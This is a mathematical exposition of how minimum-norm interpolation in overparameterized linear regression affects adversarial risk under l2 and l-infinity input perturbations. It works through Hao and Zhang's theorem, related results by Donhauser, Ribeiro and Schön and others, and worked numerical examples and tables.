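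### How much does exact interpolation cost?

Comparing the interpolator with predicting zero leaves open whether a better estimator could use the same data. Two papers give exact limits for alternatives.

Javanmard and colleagues study adversarial training, which chooses the weights that minimize the average worst-case squared error on the training set when an adversary can shift each training input by up to a given radius. They show that the limits of ‖θ̂ − θ‖₂ and ‖θ̂‖₂, which determine the adversarial risk, follow from an optimization problem in five variables. The theorem covers every positive training radius, but it covers training without perturbations only when n exceeds d, so it does not cover the minimum-norm interpolator.

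*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows that on any data set with d > n, adversarial training gives the minimum-norm interpolator if the training radius is small enough. At such a radius, moving away from the interpolator adds more to the adversarial training loss through new training errors than it removes by shortening the weight vector.

Javanmard and colleagues plot results for equal signal and noise strength, as in the table above. In their plots, when there are more features than examples, raising the training radius from zero to a moderate value lowers even the standard risk. So when the labels are this noisy, exact interpolation is a poor choice even without an adversary. Hastie and colleagues find that ridge regression with the best penalty also has a lower standard risk than the minimum-norm interpolator, at every γ and every signal-to-noise ratio in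 this model.

Noiseless labels are a harder test, because then no ridge penalty improves on the interpolator's standard risk. Donhauser and colleagues prove that a positive penalty can still reduce the adversarial risk. Their theorem gives the exact limit for ridge regression with Gaussian features of equal variance under consistent l2 attacks, which exploit only θ̂⊥, the part of θ̂ orthogonal to θ. Letting the penalty go to zero and setting r = 1, their formula gives the interpolator

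‖θ̂⊥‖₂² → 1/γ − 1/γ² + σ²/(γ − 1).

This is the full squared norm minus 1/γ², so for large γ it hardly matters whether the adversary may also move inputs along θ.

The next table shows the size of the effect at α = 0.4, the radius Donhauser and colleagues use in their plots. The figures for ridge regression come from minimizing their formula over the penalty λ. Predicting zero has a risk of 1 throughout.

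| γ | Interpolator, σ² = 0 | Best ridge, σ² = 0 | Interpolator, σ² = 0.2 | Best ridge, σ² = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

Without noise, interpolating does only mild harm. The gap is 0.02 at γ = 2 and never exceeds about 0.10 at this attack radius. Most of the interpolator's adversarial risk is its standard risk, which is 0.83 at γ = 6. With noise, the gap widens to 0.27 at γ = 2 and grows without limit as γ falls towards 1.

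Donhauser and colleagues explain the noiseless effect by splitting the weight error into a part along θ and a part orthogonal to it. The standard risk weights the two equally, but under attack the orthogonal part adds more to the risk. A small penalty λ reduces the squared length of the orthogonal part by almost as much as it increases that of the part along θ, so the standard risk hardly changes while the attack adds less error. At γ = 2, the best penalty under attack is about 0.2, which lowers ‖θ̂⊥‖₂² from 0.25 to 0.19 and raises the standard risk only from 0.50 to 0.52.

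They also simulate the model with n = 1,000, running gradient descent from zero for 2,000 steps, and the results closely match the theory. According to the formula, the best penalty increases with γ and is about 15 at γ = 6, which shrinks the weights so much that ridge regression does only 1% better than predicting zero. When γ exceeds π/(2α²), which is about 9.8 at this radius, the best penalty without noise is infinite, so the most robust ridge estimate is zero.

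## Why does absorbing noise in low-variance directions raise the adversarial risk?

When inputs vary equally in all directions, any noise that lengthens θ̂ also worsens predictions on clean inputs. In benign overfitting, most of the noise goes into directions where inputs hardly vary, so it can lengthen θ̂ with little effect on those predictions. But the harm an l2 attack can do depends on the Euclidean length of θ̂, in which a weight on a low-variance direction counts as much as a weight on a high-variance one. Hao and Zhang prove that under benign overfitting this length goes to infinity unless the label noise is very small.

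### The length of the noise part

The average squared length of the noise part is σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ for any covariance, as it was for equal variances. The cross term between signal and noise averages to zero, which leaves

E‖θ̂‖₂² = ‖Φθ‖₂² + σ²·tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹),

where Φ is again the projection onto the span of the training inputs.

The trace of the inverse is the sum of 1/μ over the eigenvalues μ of XXᵀ, so the smallest eigenvalues matter most. XXᵀ is the sum of the head's Gram matrix and the tail's. The tail's Gram matrix is roughly T times the identity, so on its own it would have n eigenvalues of about T. The head's Gram matrix has rank at most k*. Adding it lifts at most k* of those eigenvalues, roughly to nλᵢ + T, and leaves the other n − k* near T. Hence

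tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹) ≈ (n − k*)/T + (sum of 1/(nλᵢ + T) over the head).

Each head term is below 1/T. If k* is small next to n, the noise part therefore has a squared length of about σ²n/T.

The eigenvalue bounds of Bartlett and colleagues make this rigorous up to constants. With probability exponentially close to one, every eigenvalue of XXᵀ is at least a fixed fraction of T, and at most k* exceed a fixed multiple of T. The trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ therefore lies between two constant multiples of n/T.

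The tail of each training input is a vector of squared length about T, nearly orthogonal to the tails of the others. To shift the prediction for example i by εᵢ without disturbing the other predictions, the interpolator can add εᵢ/T times that vector to the weights. This addition has squared length εᵢ²/T. The n additions are nearly orthogonal, so their sum has squared length about σ²n/T. When T is smaller, the tail vectors are shorter, so θ̂ has to include larger multiples of them to fit the same noise.

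For equal variances, the formula nearly agrees with the exact result when γ is large. With d features of variance 1 and d far above n, the whole spectrum is in the tail and T = d, so the formula gives σ²n/d = σ²/γ, while the exact limit is σ²/(γ − 1). Here T is larger than n, and the noise part has a small norm.

The ratio T/n is also the built-in ridge penalty, so the squared length of the noise part is roughly σ² divided by that penalty. A weak penalty lets the interpolator recover the signal but also leaves the noise part large.

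### What ordinary inputs and attacked inputs pick up

The noise in the tail weights adds only about σ²n/R_k* to the standard risk, although its squared length is about σ²n/T. The ratio of these two quantities is

T/R_k* = (sum of λᵢ² over the tail) / (sum of λᵢ over the tail).

This is a weighted average of the tail variances, with more weight on the larger ones, so it serves as a typical tail variance. On clean inputs, the squared error from the tail noise is its squared length times this typical variance. Under an l2 attack, the squared length is multiplied by α² instead. The attack therefore causes more error through the tail than ordinary variation does once α exceeds the square root of the typical tail variance.

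The standard and adversarial risks differ because fresh and perturbed inputs align differently with the weights. The noise weights on the tail are a combination of the training inputs' tails, with coefficients of about εᵢ/T. A fresh input's tail is almost orthogonal to all of these, so their contributions to its prediction are small and largely cancel. The attacker moves the input along θ̂, which adds a little of every training input, with signs that make all n contributions shift the prediction in the same direction. Hao and Zhang similarly explain that the near-orthogonality of the tail features keeps the standard risk low, and that the worst-case perturbation destroys this near-orthogonality.

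### A worked example

Suppose there are n = 1,000 training examples, and the Gaussian inputs have variance 1 in one direction and variance 0.00001 in each of a million others. Then k* = 1, T = 10 and R_1 = 1,000,000. Let θ be the unit vector along the high-variance direction, and let σ² = 1 and α = 0.1.

For Gaussian inputs, the eigenvalues of the tail's Gram matrix lie between about T(1 − √(n/N))² and T(1 + √(n/N))², where N is the number of tail directions. Here that range is 9.4 to 10.6, so 10 times the identity approximates the matrix well.

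The head weight shrinks by a factor of 1,000/1,010, which adds about 0.0001 to the standard risk. Noise in the head weight adds another 0.001, and noise in the tail weights adds 0.001 more, for a standard risk of about 0.002. The squared norm of θ̂ is about 101, of which the signal accounts for 0.99 and the noise for about 100. Putting these values into the exact Gaussian formula gives

adversarial risk ≈ 0.002 + 0.07 + 1.01 ≈ 1.1.

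The minimum-norm interpolator is nearly perfect on clean inputs, but its adversarial risk is slightly above 1, which is the risk of predicting zero for every input. The true weights have an adversarial risk of 0.01.

There are a million tail weights, each typically about 0.01 in size. On a clean input, their combined effect on the prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.03. A shift of length 0.1 along θ̂ changes the prediction by 1, whereas a shift of the same length in a random direction changes it by about 0.001. With Gaussian noise, the squared norm of θ̂ is about 100 and varies across training sets with a standard deviation of only about 4.5, so rare extreme training sets do not drive the average.

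The next table repeats the calculation with the number of weak directions growing as n² and their total variance fixed at 10.

| n | Weak directions | Standard risk | ‖θ̂‖₂² | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁴ with variance 10⁻³ | 0.027 | 11 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 10⁶ with variance 10⁻⁵ | 0.002 | 101 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 10⁸ with variance 10⁻⁷ | 0.0002 | 1,001 | 10.1 |

The standard risk falls tenfold from the second row to the third, while the adversarial risk rises about ninefold. The true weights have an adversarial risk of 0.01 in every row.

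The adversarial risk can grow with n even when the features stay fixed. With the same million weak directions, increasing n from 100 to 1,000 lowers the standard risk from 0.017 to 0.002 but raises the adversarial risk from 0.19 to 1.1. Each additional noisy label adds about σ²/T = 0.1 to the squared norm. At n = 10,000, the adversarial risk is 10.6. The standard risk also rises back to 0.01, because the tail has too few directions to dilute the noise. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, find a similar effect in a nonlinear setting where the true function only has to be smooth, and call it the curse of sample size. They also caution that results such as Hao and Zhang's depend heavily on the data distribution and the linear model.

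### The theorem of Hao and Zhang

Theorem 1 of Hao and Zhang concerns l2 attacks on the minimum-norm interpolator. The spectrum, θ and σ² may all change with n, under the following assumptions:

- The inputs have independent components after a rotation and rescaling, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, as in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues.
- The label noise has mean zero and variance σ² > 0 at every input.
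- θ has a finite, nonzero l2 norm, and each of its coordinates has a random sign, independent of the others and of the training inputs.
- For some constant b in the definition of k*, overfitting is benign: k*/n, n/R_k* and both terms of the bias bound tend to zero.
- The noise variance σ² is of larger order than T/n, meaning that σ²n/T tends to infinity.

Then the standard risk tends to zero, and for every attack radius α > 0, the adversarial risk divided by α² tends to infinity. The risks are averaged over the label noise and the signs of θ, so both limits hold in probability over only the training inputs.

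Given the law for the noise part, the last assumption means that the noise part grows without limit. The theorem's main content is therefore the law itself and the fact that this growth is compatible with benign overfitting. In many cases, benign overfitting even implies this growth. The head bias, the first term of the bias bound, is at least (T/n)²‖θ_head‖₂²/λ₁, where θ_head is the part of θ in the head. If λ₁ stays bounded and ‖θ_head‖₂ stays away from zero, the head bias can vanish only if T/n also vanishes. For a constant σ², the noise condition then holds.

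The theorem places no upper limit on σ², but the standard risk includes the term σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*), so if σ² grows with n, it must grow slowly enough for this term to vanish. Hao and Zhang write that the lower bound nσ²/T grows "superlinearly" in nσ². That would require T to tend to zero, which the assumptions do not imply. In the worked example, T stays at 10 and the bound grows linearly. If T grows with n, the bound grows more slowly than linearly.

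The adversarial risk diverges even without the random signs. For any fixed θ, the cross term between signal and noise averages to zero over the label noise, so the full σ²n/T remains. The signs matter for the terms in the paper's lower bounds that involve the signal.

The theorem's constants are too large to be of practical use. The proof in the appendix requires b to exceed the square of a large constant, so b must be above 10¹⁴ for Gaussian inputs. With n = 1,000, the condition r_k ≥ bn would then require more than 10¹⁷ tail directions. The worked example has only a million, and its numbers come instead from the much sharper eigenvalue range for Gaussian inputs with equal tail variances.

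The paper's main text contains proofs and no experiments. The latest version found is the January 2024 revision. Hao's 2024 master's thesis, *The impacts of over-parameterization under distribution shift*, restates the result. In March 2026, Hao's web page still listed the original paper as a preprint.

### How the proof bounds the norm

The eigenvalue argument above is enough for the interpolator. Hao and Zhang use a longer argument that bounds the weight on each direction separately and also covers ridge penalties.

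Let zᵢ be the vector of the n training inputs' coordinates along direction i, divided by √λᵢ so that each entry has variance 1. Then XXᵀ is the sum of λᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ over all directions, and

tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹) = sum over i of λᵢ·zᵢᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²zᵢ.

The i-th term, multiplied by σ², is the expected squared weight that the noise puts on direction i. It is awkward to bound directly because zᵢ also appears inside XXᵀ. The proof therefore removes direction i from the matrix and works with A₋ᵢ = XXᵀ − λᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ, which is independent of zᵢ. Write q for zᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹zᵢ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change, turns the i-th term into

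λᵢ·zᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻²zᵢ / (1 + λᵢq)².

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, zᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻²zᵢ is at least q²/‖zᵢ‖₂². The squared length of zᵢ is at most a constant times n with high probability, so the i-th term is at least a constant times

(1/(nλᵢ)) · (λᵢq/(1 + λᵢq))².

This expression increases with q, so the proof now needs a lower bound on q. At most k* eigenvalues of A₋ᵢ exceed a constant multiple of T. Project zᵢ onto the span of the eigenvectors that belong to the other n − k*. Because zᵢ is independent of A₋ᵢ and k* is small compared with n, the projection keeps at least a fixed fraction of the squared length of zᵢ, which is about n. On this subspace, A₋ᵢ⁻¹ multiplies every squared length by at least a constant over T. So q is at least a constant times n/T, and the i-th term is at least a constant times

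(1/(nλᵢ)) · (1 + T/(nλᵢ))⁻².

For a tail direction, the definition of k* gives λᵢ ≤ T/(bn), so T/(nλᵢ) is at least b. The 1 in the bracket therefore changes the term only by a constant factor, and the term is at least of order nλᵢ/T². The tail λᵢ sum to T, so the tail terms together contribute at least a constant times nT/T² = n/T.

The bound for each direction fails with probability at most 5e^(−n/c) for some constant c, but there may be infinitely many directions, so adding up the failure probabilities would give a useless result. The proof instead uses a lemma from Bartlett and colleagues. If each of a set of nonnegative variables exceeds its own threshold with probability at least 1 − p, then their sum exceeds half the sum of the thresholds with probability at least 1 − 2p. This holds because the thresholds that the variables fail to exceed make up, on average, at most a fraction p of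 the total, so by Markov's inequality they make up more than half of it with probability at most 2p. The lower bound on the sum over the tail directions therefore holds, up to a factor of two, even if the bounds for a few of them fail.

With the corresponding calculation for the signal, the lower bound on E‖θ̂‖₂² becomes a constant times the sum of three expressions:

- (σ²/λᵢ + nθᵢ²) · min(1/n, nλᵢ²/T²), summed over the head;
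- σ²n/T;
- (nλᵢ/T)²θᵢ², summed over the tail.

For a strong head direction the minimum is 1/n, which gives θᵢ² + σ²/(nλᵢ), where the second term is the usual variance of a least-squares weight. The noise terms over the whole head sum to at most σ²k*/T, which is small next to σ²n/T. The tail signal enters with the factor nλᵢ/T because the interpolator scales down a true tail weight by about that factor. If ‖θ‖₂ stays bounded, all the signal terms do too, so only the absorbed noise can make the bound diverge. Multiplying the bound by α² gives the lower bound on the adversarial risk.

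### Why the tail energy cannot satisfy both demands

The tail energy T appears in the numerator of the head bias and in the denominator of the squared noise norm. Combining the two formulas shows how they constrain each other. Up to constants,

(squared length of the noise part) · √(head bias) ≥ σ²‖θ_head‖₂/√λ₁.

In the worked example, both sides equal 1, since the left side is 100 × √0.0001. To reduce the bias a hundredfold, T must fall tenfold, which makes the squared length of the noise part ten times larger.

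Adding weak directions has the opposite effect on T. In the next table, n is still 1,000 and the tail variance is still 0.00001, but the number of weak directions varies.

| Weak directions | T | Standard risk | ‖θ̂‖₂² | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10 | 0.002 | 101 | 1.1 |
| 10⁷ | 100 | 0.009 | 10.9 | 0.17 |
| 10⁸ | 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.36 |

A tenfold increase in features makes the interpolator much more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean inputs. After another tenfold increase, the built-in penalty halves the weight that carries the signal, and the adversarial risk rises again. For these values of σ² and α, no number of weak directions brings the adversarial risk below about 0.15, which is 15 times the risk of the true weights.

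The table also helps with a disagreement in the literature. Hao and Zhang present their theorem as disproving a natural conjecture from Bubeck and Sellke's work that overparameterization with benign overfitting should improve robustness. Bubeck and Sellke showed that many parameters are necessary for a smooth fit to noisy data, but this does not make them sufficient. Here extra features shorten θ̂ if they raise T. With a fixed signal, benign overfitting requires T/n to tend to zero, which limits how much extra features can shorten θ̂.

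### Two slowly decaying spectra

The worked example has a clear gap between strong and weak directions. Hao and Zhang also give two spectra without such a gap, which they adapt from Bartlett and colleagues.

In one example, the eigenvalues are λᵢ = i^(−(1+1/√n)) for every i, with σ² = n^(−1/4) and θᵢ² = 1/(i·log²(i + 1)). For the relevant values of k, the sum T of the eigenvalues after index k is about √n. Dividing T by the next eigenvalue gives r_k ≈ k√n, which reaches a constant multiple of n at an index k* of order √n. The squared eigenvalues after k* sum to about 1/k*, so R_k* is of order T²k* = n^(3/2).

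The other spectrum is λᵢ = 1/i, cut off after e^(n^(3/4)) directions, with σ² = 1/log n and θᵢ² = 1/(i·log³ i). (The formula for θᵢ² should use log³(i + 1), since log 1 = 0.) The tail sum T is now about n^(3/4), and k* is of order n^(1/4). By the same rule, R_k* is of order T²k* = n^(7/4). The paper gives n^(3/2), which omits the factor k*, but correcting this only reduces the noise's contribution to the risk on clean inputs.

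The table gives the rates for both spectra and for the one-spike example with n² weak directions. Constant factors are omitted.

| | One spike, T = 10 | λᵢ = i^(−(1+1/√n)) | λᵢ = 1/i, cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ² | 1 | n^(−1/4) | 1/log n |
| T/n | 1/n | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) |
| k* | 1 | n^(1/2) | n^(1/4) |
| R_k* | n² | n^(3/2) | n^(7/4) |
| Noise cost on clean inputs | 1/n | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/4)/log n |
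| Bias | 1/n² | n^(−1/2)/log² n | n^(−1/4)/log³ n |
| Squared length of noise part | n | n^(1/4) | n^(1/4)/log n |

In all three cases the standard risk tends to zero and the adversarial risk at a fixed α tends to infinity, but the rates are very different. For the spectrum i^(−(1+1/√n)), the squared length of the noise part grows tenfold when the amount of data grows 10,000-fold. For the truncated spectrum 1/i, an increase from n = 10⁴ to n = 10⁸ raises n^(1/4)/log n only from 1.1 to 5.4. That spectrum also has e^1000 directions at n = 10⁴, a number with 435 digits. These examples show that the theorem's assumptions can all hold at once, but they give little indication of how large the adversarial risk would be at realistic sample sizes.

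### Without noise, the norm cannot grow

If the labels contain no noise, θ̂ = Φθ. A projection never lengthens a vector, so ‖θ̂‖₂ ≤ ‖θ‖₂ for every training set and every input distribution. The adversarial risk is then at most (√R + α‖θ‖₂)², where R is the standard risk. If R tends to zero, this bound tends to α²‖θ‖₂², the adversarial risk of the true weights. Hao and Zhang conclude that the vulnerability comes from fitting the noise.

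Removing the noise from the worked example reduces the squared norm from 101 to 0.99 and the adversarial risk from 1.1 to 0.012, close to the true weights' risk of 0.01. At σ² = T/n = 0.01, the labels are still very accurate, since the noise has only a tenth of the signal's standard deviation. But the noise part is already about as long as the signal part, and the adversarial risk is about 0.022.

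Label noise also seems to be one cause of adversarial vulnerability in neural networks, though it is not the only one. *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* supports this with theory and experiments. The paper finds mislabeled images in MNIST and CIFAR, and reports that networks trained to resist attacks do not fit some of them. Removing the noisy labels did not by itself make networks robust. The projection argument gives no reason to expect otherwise, because it assumes a linear target with a bounded norm and a standard risk that tends to zero.

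Even for linear models, the argument applies only to the Euclidean norm. For example, projecting θ = (1, 0) onto the single training input (2, 1) gives (0.8, 0.4). The l2 norm falls from 1 to 0.89, but the l1 norm, which determines the damage from an l-infinity attack, rises from 1 to 1.2.

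## Why can an l-infinity attack do damage where an l2 attack does little?

The extra error from an l-infinity attack depends on ‖θ̂‖₁, which can be large even when θ̂ is short. For any vector v with d coordinates,

‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁ ≤ √d·‖v‖₂,

and Szarek and Wolff (2024), in *Radii of Euclidean sections of ℓp-balls*, note that neither side can be improved. The norms are equal if v has a single nonzero coordinate, and differ by the full factor √d if all coordinates have the same absolute size. With a million features, a weight vector of length 1 can have an l1 norm anywhere between 1 and 1,000.

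An l-infinity attack of radius α can move each of the d features by α, which is a step of Euclidean length α√d, so the factor √d is also the ratio of the attack's length to its radius. The minimum-norm interpolator usually spreads its weights over so many features that the attack does most of the damage an l2 attack of length α√d could do.

### The weights shrink but their sum does not

When the features are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and d is much larger than n, the squared length of θ̂ is about (r² + σ²)n/d, where r is ‖θ‖₂ as before. So ‖θ̂‖₂ shrinks like √(n/d) as features are added. A typical weight has size √(r² + σ²)·√n/d, so the absolute values of all d weights add up to order √n, however large d is.

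If the attack limits the l_p norm of the change, with p between 2 and infinity, the result lies between the l2 and l-infinity cases. The relevant norm of θ̂ is of order √n/d^(1/p), which falls as d grows, though slowly when p is large. Extra features therefore give some protection for any finite p in this range, but none in the l-infinity case.

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, describe the problem as a mismatch of norms. Their upper bound on the gap between the square roots of the adversarial and standard risks contains a factor of √d for a minimum-l2-norm interpolator under an l-infinity attack. The bound for a minimum-l1-norm interpolator doesn't have this factor. But the √d multiplies ‖θ̂‖₂, which falls like 1/√d when the features have variance 1, so in that case the bound levels off as d grows.

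### Conjecture 10 and the constant 0.8

The signal part Φθ is the projection of θ onto the span of the training inputs. For rotation-invariant inputs, this span is a uniformly random n-dimensional subspace. Ribeiro and Schön conjecture (Conjecture 10) that the average of ‖Φθ‖₁ over such subspaces is c√n·‖θ‖₂, and they estimate from 100 simulated projections that c is about 0.8.

A short calculation suggests where the 0.8 comes from. Split Φθ into a multiple of θ and a remainder orthogonal to θ. The multiple is about n/d, so the squared lengths of the two pieces are about r²(n/d)² and r²(n/d)(1 − n/d). When d is much larger than n, almost all the length is in the remainder. Rotating the inputs about θ doesn't change their distribution, so the remainder is equally likely to point in any direction orthogonal to θ. In high dimension, the coordinates of such a random vector behave like independent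 Gaussians, here with variance r²n/d². The average absolute value of a standard Gaussian is √(2/π), so the d coordinates contribute

d · √(2/π) · r√n/d = √(2/π)·√n·r ≈ 0.80√n·r.

However, the conjecture is false as an exact identity. At d = n the training inputs span the whole space, so Φθ = θ and ‖Φθ‖₁ = ‖θ‖₁, which ranges from r to √n·r depending on θ. The same splitting argument gives the constant for other ratios, and the table shows its large-n value for the two extreme kinds of θ.

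| γ = d/n | θ has one nonzero weight | θ has d equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

If θ has a uniformly random direction, so does Φθ, and the constant is close to 0.80 at every γ, including γ = 1. So a simulation that draws θ this way would not reveal the problem.

No published proof of the conjecture as stated seems to exist, but older results on random subspaces settle the case of d much larger than n. Indyk and Szarek (2010), in *Almost-Euclidean subspaces of ℓ1^N via tensor products*, state a version of Dvoretzky's theorem, a classical result on nearly spherical slices of convex bodies. Choose any ε between 0 and 1. If n is at most a certain constant times ε²d, then in more than 99% of n-dimensional subspaces every vector v satisfies

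‖v‖₁ = √(2/π)·√d·‖v‖₂,

up to a relative error of about ε. Since the length of Φθ is close to r√(n/d), this gives 0.80√n·r. Ribeiro and Schön prove that ‖Φθ‖₁ rarely strays far from its average, so the average must have the same constant.

The theorem covers every vector in the subspace at once, so it applies to θ̂ whether the labels are pure signal, pure noise, or chosen by someone who has seen the inputs. Szarek and Wolff prove that when n is large, every n-dimensional subspace, random or not, contains a vector whose ratio ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂ is not noticeably above √(2/π)·√d. In this sense, no other inputs could guarantee noticeably more exposure to l-infinity attacks across all labels than Gaussian inputs do.

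When d/n stays bounded, a theorem of Han and Xu (2023), in *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators*, applies instead. It assumes Gaussian inputs, a ratio d/n bounded away from 1, and label noise that doesn't vanish. Any function of θ̂ that changes by no more than the Euclidean distance θ̂ moves is then close to its average under a much simpler Gaussian model. Han and Xu point out that ‖θ̂‖₁/√d is such a function. Solving their equations for features of variance 1 gives

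θ̂ᵢ ≈ θᵢ/γ + (s/√d)·Zᵢ, where s² = r²(γ − 1)/γ² + σ²/(γ − 1)

and the Zᵢ are independent standard Gaussians. Each weight is a shrunken copy of the true one plus Gaussian scatter, caused partly by label noise and partly by the random projection. If θ has a random direction, or if γ is large, this leads to

‖θ̂‖₁² ≈ (2/π)·n·(r² + σ²γ/(γ − 1)).

The signal doesn't have to be stronger than the noise for ‖θ̂‖₁ to be of order √n, because the signal and noise parts of θ̂ are nearly orthogonal and their squared lengths approximately add. Ribeiro and Schön require a sufficiently stronger signal because they subtract a worst-case bound on the noise part from the signal part.

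### What the simulation shows

Ribeiro and Schön simulate equal-variance features with n = 100, r² = σ² = 1 and α = 2, using ten runs at each ratio. They report that the l-infinity risk closely follows its upper bound, (√R + α√d·‖θ̂‖₂)², where R is the standard risk. The values in the table are calculated from the formulas above, assuming that θ has a random direction and measuring error against x·θ.

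| γ | ‖θ̂‖₂ | ‖θ̂‖₁ | Risk, l2 attack | Risk, l-infinity attack | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 13.8 | 12.3 | 820 | 1,286 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 11.6 | 3.3 | 576 | 904 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 11.3 | 1.5 | 549 | 862 |

The predicted l-infinity risk is about 64% (0.80 squared) of the upper bound in every row, so the bound is too high by a constant factor of about 1.6. As γ increases from 2 to 100, the l2 risk falls by a factor of eight, towards 1, the risk of predicting zero, while the l-infinity risk falls by a third and then levels off near 546.

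These l-infinity risks are so large partly because the attack is extreme. At α = 2, it shifts every feature by two standard deviations, which makes the perturbation about twice as long as the input. But at a smaller radius of α = 0.1, with γ = 100, the l-infinity attack still raises the risk from 1.0 to 4.1, while the l2 attack raises it only to 1.02.

Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai (2021), in *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model*, object to set-ups like this one, in which the adversary can perturb the features of an overparameterized linear model directly. They consider such an adversary unreasonably powerful because it controls more dimensions than there are training examples. In their own model, the adversary can change only a one-dimensional input from which the features are computed. Their objection seems strongest for l-infinity attacks, because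 the Euclidean length of the permitted change also grows with every added feature.

Whether a large ‖θ̂‖₁ is a drawback of interpolation also depends on the true weights θ, since the true model has risk α²‖θ‖₁² under the same l-infinity attack. At γ = 100 in the table, ‖θ̂‖₁² is about 128. If θ has l2 norm 1 and a single nonzero weight, ‖θ‖₁² is 1, and the interpolator's attack term α²‖θ̂‖₁² is about 128 times the true model's risk. If θ has the same l2 norm but is spread evenly over all 10,000 features, ‖θ‖₁² is 10,000, and the true model is far more vulnerable to the attack than the interpolator, which has recovered little of the signal.

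### Weak features: damage without overfitting

A large l1 norm doesn't require overfitting, or even training data. Ribeiro and Schön show this with an example adapted from a classification problem of Tsipras and colleagues. The target y is a standard Gaussian variable, and each of the d features is a faint, noisy copy of it:

xⱼ = (y + zⱼ)/√d,

where the zⱼ are independent standard Gaussians. (The paper defines the features through a scale η and prints η = 1/√d, but its results require η = √d, with 1/η as a standard deviation.) The average squared length of the input is 2 for every d.

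Each feature alone is a weak predictor of y, but averaging across features removes most of the noise. If every weight is 1/√d, the prediction is y plus the average of the zⱼ, and the standard risk is 1/d. Ribeiro and Schön call this predictor optimal, although multiplying its weights by d/(d + 1) lowers the risk to 1/(d + 1), a negligible difference when d is large.

The weights have l2 norm 1 and l1 norm √d. Putting these into the exact Gaussian formula, with y as the target, gives

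- 1/d + 1.60α/√d + α² under an l2 attack;
- 1/d + 1.60α + α²d under an l-infinity attack.

For α = 0.1 and d = 100, the l2 risk is 0.036 and the l-infinity risk is 1.17, which is worse than the risk of 1 from always predicting zero. At d = 10,000, the l2 risk falls to 0.012, but the l-infinity risk rises to about 100. Averaging cancels independent errors in the features, but not errors from an adversary who pushes all the features the same way.

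This predictor uses the true distribution and fits no noise, so the l-infinity risk can grow with d even without interpolation. Ribeiro and Schön find a similar effect when they fit the minimum-norm solution to a training set drawn from this model. The growth depends on holding α fixed while each feature's standard deviation, √(2/d), shrinks as d increases.

### Noise in a flat tail

Under benign overfitting, the tail noise already makes θ̂ long. If the tail directions are features, an l-infinity attack can exploit this noise further. The estimate below is a new calculation, not a published theorem, and combines the squared length σ²n/T of the noise part with the Gaussian argument above.

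Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and nearly all of the d features belong to the tail, each with the same small variance λ_tail, so that T ≈ d·λ_tail. Rotating the tail features among themselves leaves their distribution unchanged. The tail noise is therefore equally likely to point in any direction within the tail, and its l1 norm is about √(2/π)·√d times its length. Hence

‖noise part‖₁² ≈ (2/π)·d·σ²n/T ≈ (2/π)·σ²n/λ_tail.

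The squared l1 norm of the noise part is larger than its squared l2 norm by a factor of (2/π)d, which cancels the l2 norm's dependence on d. Adding more weak features of the same variance therefore reduces the noise part's l2 norm but not its l1 norm.

The worked example with n = 1,000, σ² = 1 and one strong feature carrying a unit signal shows the difference. The weak features again have variance 0.00001, but the strong direction now lies along a coordinate axis.

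| Weak features | ‖θ̂‖₂² | ‖θ̂‖₁ | ‖θ̂‖₁ with noiseless labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 101 | 8,000 | 80 |
| 10⁷ | 10.9 | 8,000 | 730 |
| 10⁸ | 1.5 | 8,900 | 4,000 |

In the first row, an l2 attack of radius 0.1 shifts the prediction by about 1. An l-infinity attack produces the same shift with a radius of 0.000125, which is 4% of a weak feature's standard deviation. The Euclidean length of that attack is 0.125, only slightly longer than the l2 attack. Its l-infinity radius is much smaller because the attack is spread over a million features.

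The last column is more surprising. Without label noise, ‖θ̂‖₂ can never exceed ‖θ‖₂, but the l1 norm has no such limit. The built-in ridge penalty shrinks the strong weight by about 1% in the first row, so the strong feature leaves 1% of each label unexplained. To fit the labels exactly, the interpolator has to make up the remainder with the weak features. Write λ₁ for the variance of the strong feature and θ₁ for its true weight. When T/n is small next to λ₁, the squared l1 norm of these extra weights is about

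(2/π)·d·(T/n)·θ₁²/λ₁.

The interpolator's million spurious weights have a squared l2 norm of only about 0.01, but their absolute values add up to about 79, compared with an l1 norm of 1 for the true weights. At α = 0.1, the risk is about 64 under an l-infinity attack and 0.012 under an l2 attack.

If the number of weak features grows as n² with T fixed at 10, the expression is proportional to n. The standard risk then tends to zero, while the l-infinity risk at a fixed α grows without limit, even though the labels contain no noise. Hao and Zhang's conclusion about l2 attacks, that the vulnerability comes from fitting noise, therefore does not hold for l-infinity attacks. As in the weak-features example, α stays fixed while the standard deviation of the tail features shrinks.

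### The choice of coordinates

Rotating the coordinate system leaves ‖θ̂‖₂ unchanged, so results about l2 attacks can be stated in terms of the covariance eigenvalues and the position of θ relative to the eigenvectors. Results about l-infinity attacks also depend on how the eigenvectors line up with the individual features. Similarly, when Han and Xu measure estimation error in general l_q norms, the l2 case reduces to the spectrum of the data matrix, but the other norms also involve its singular vectors.

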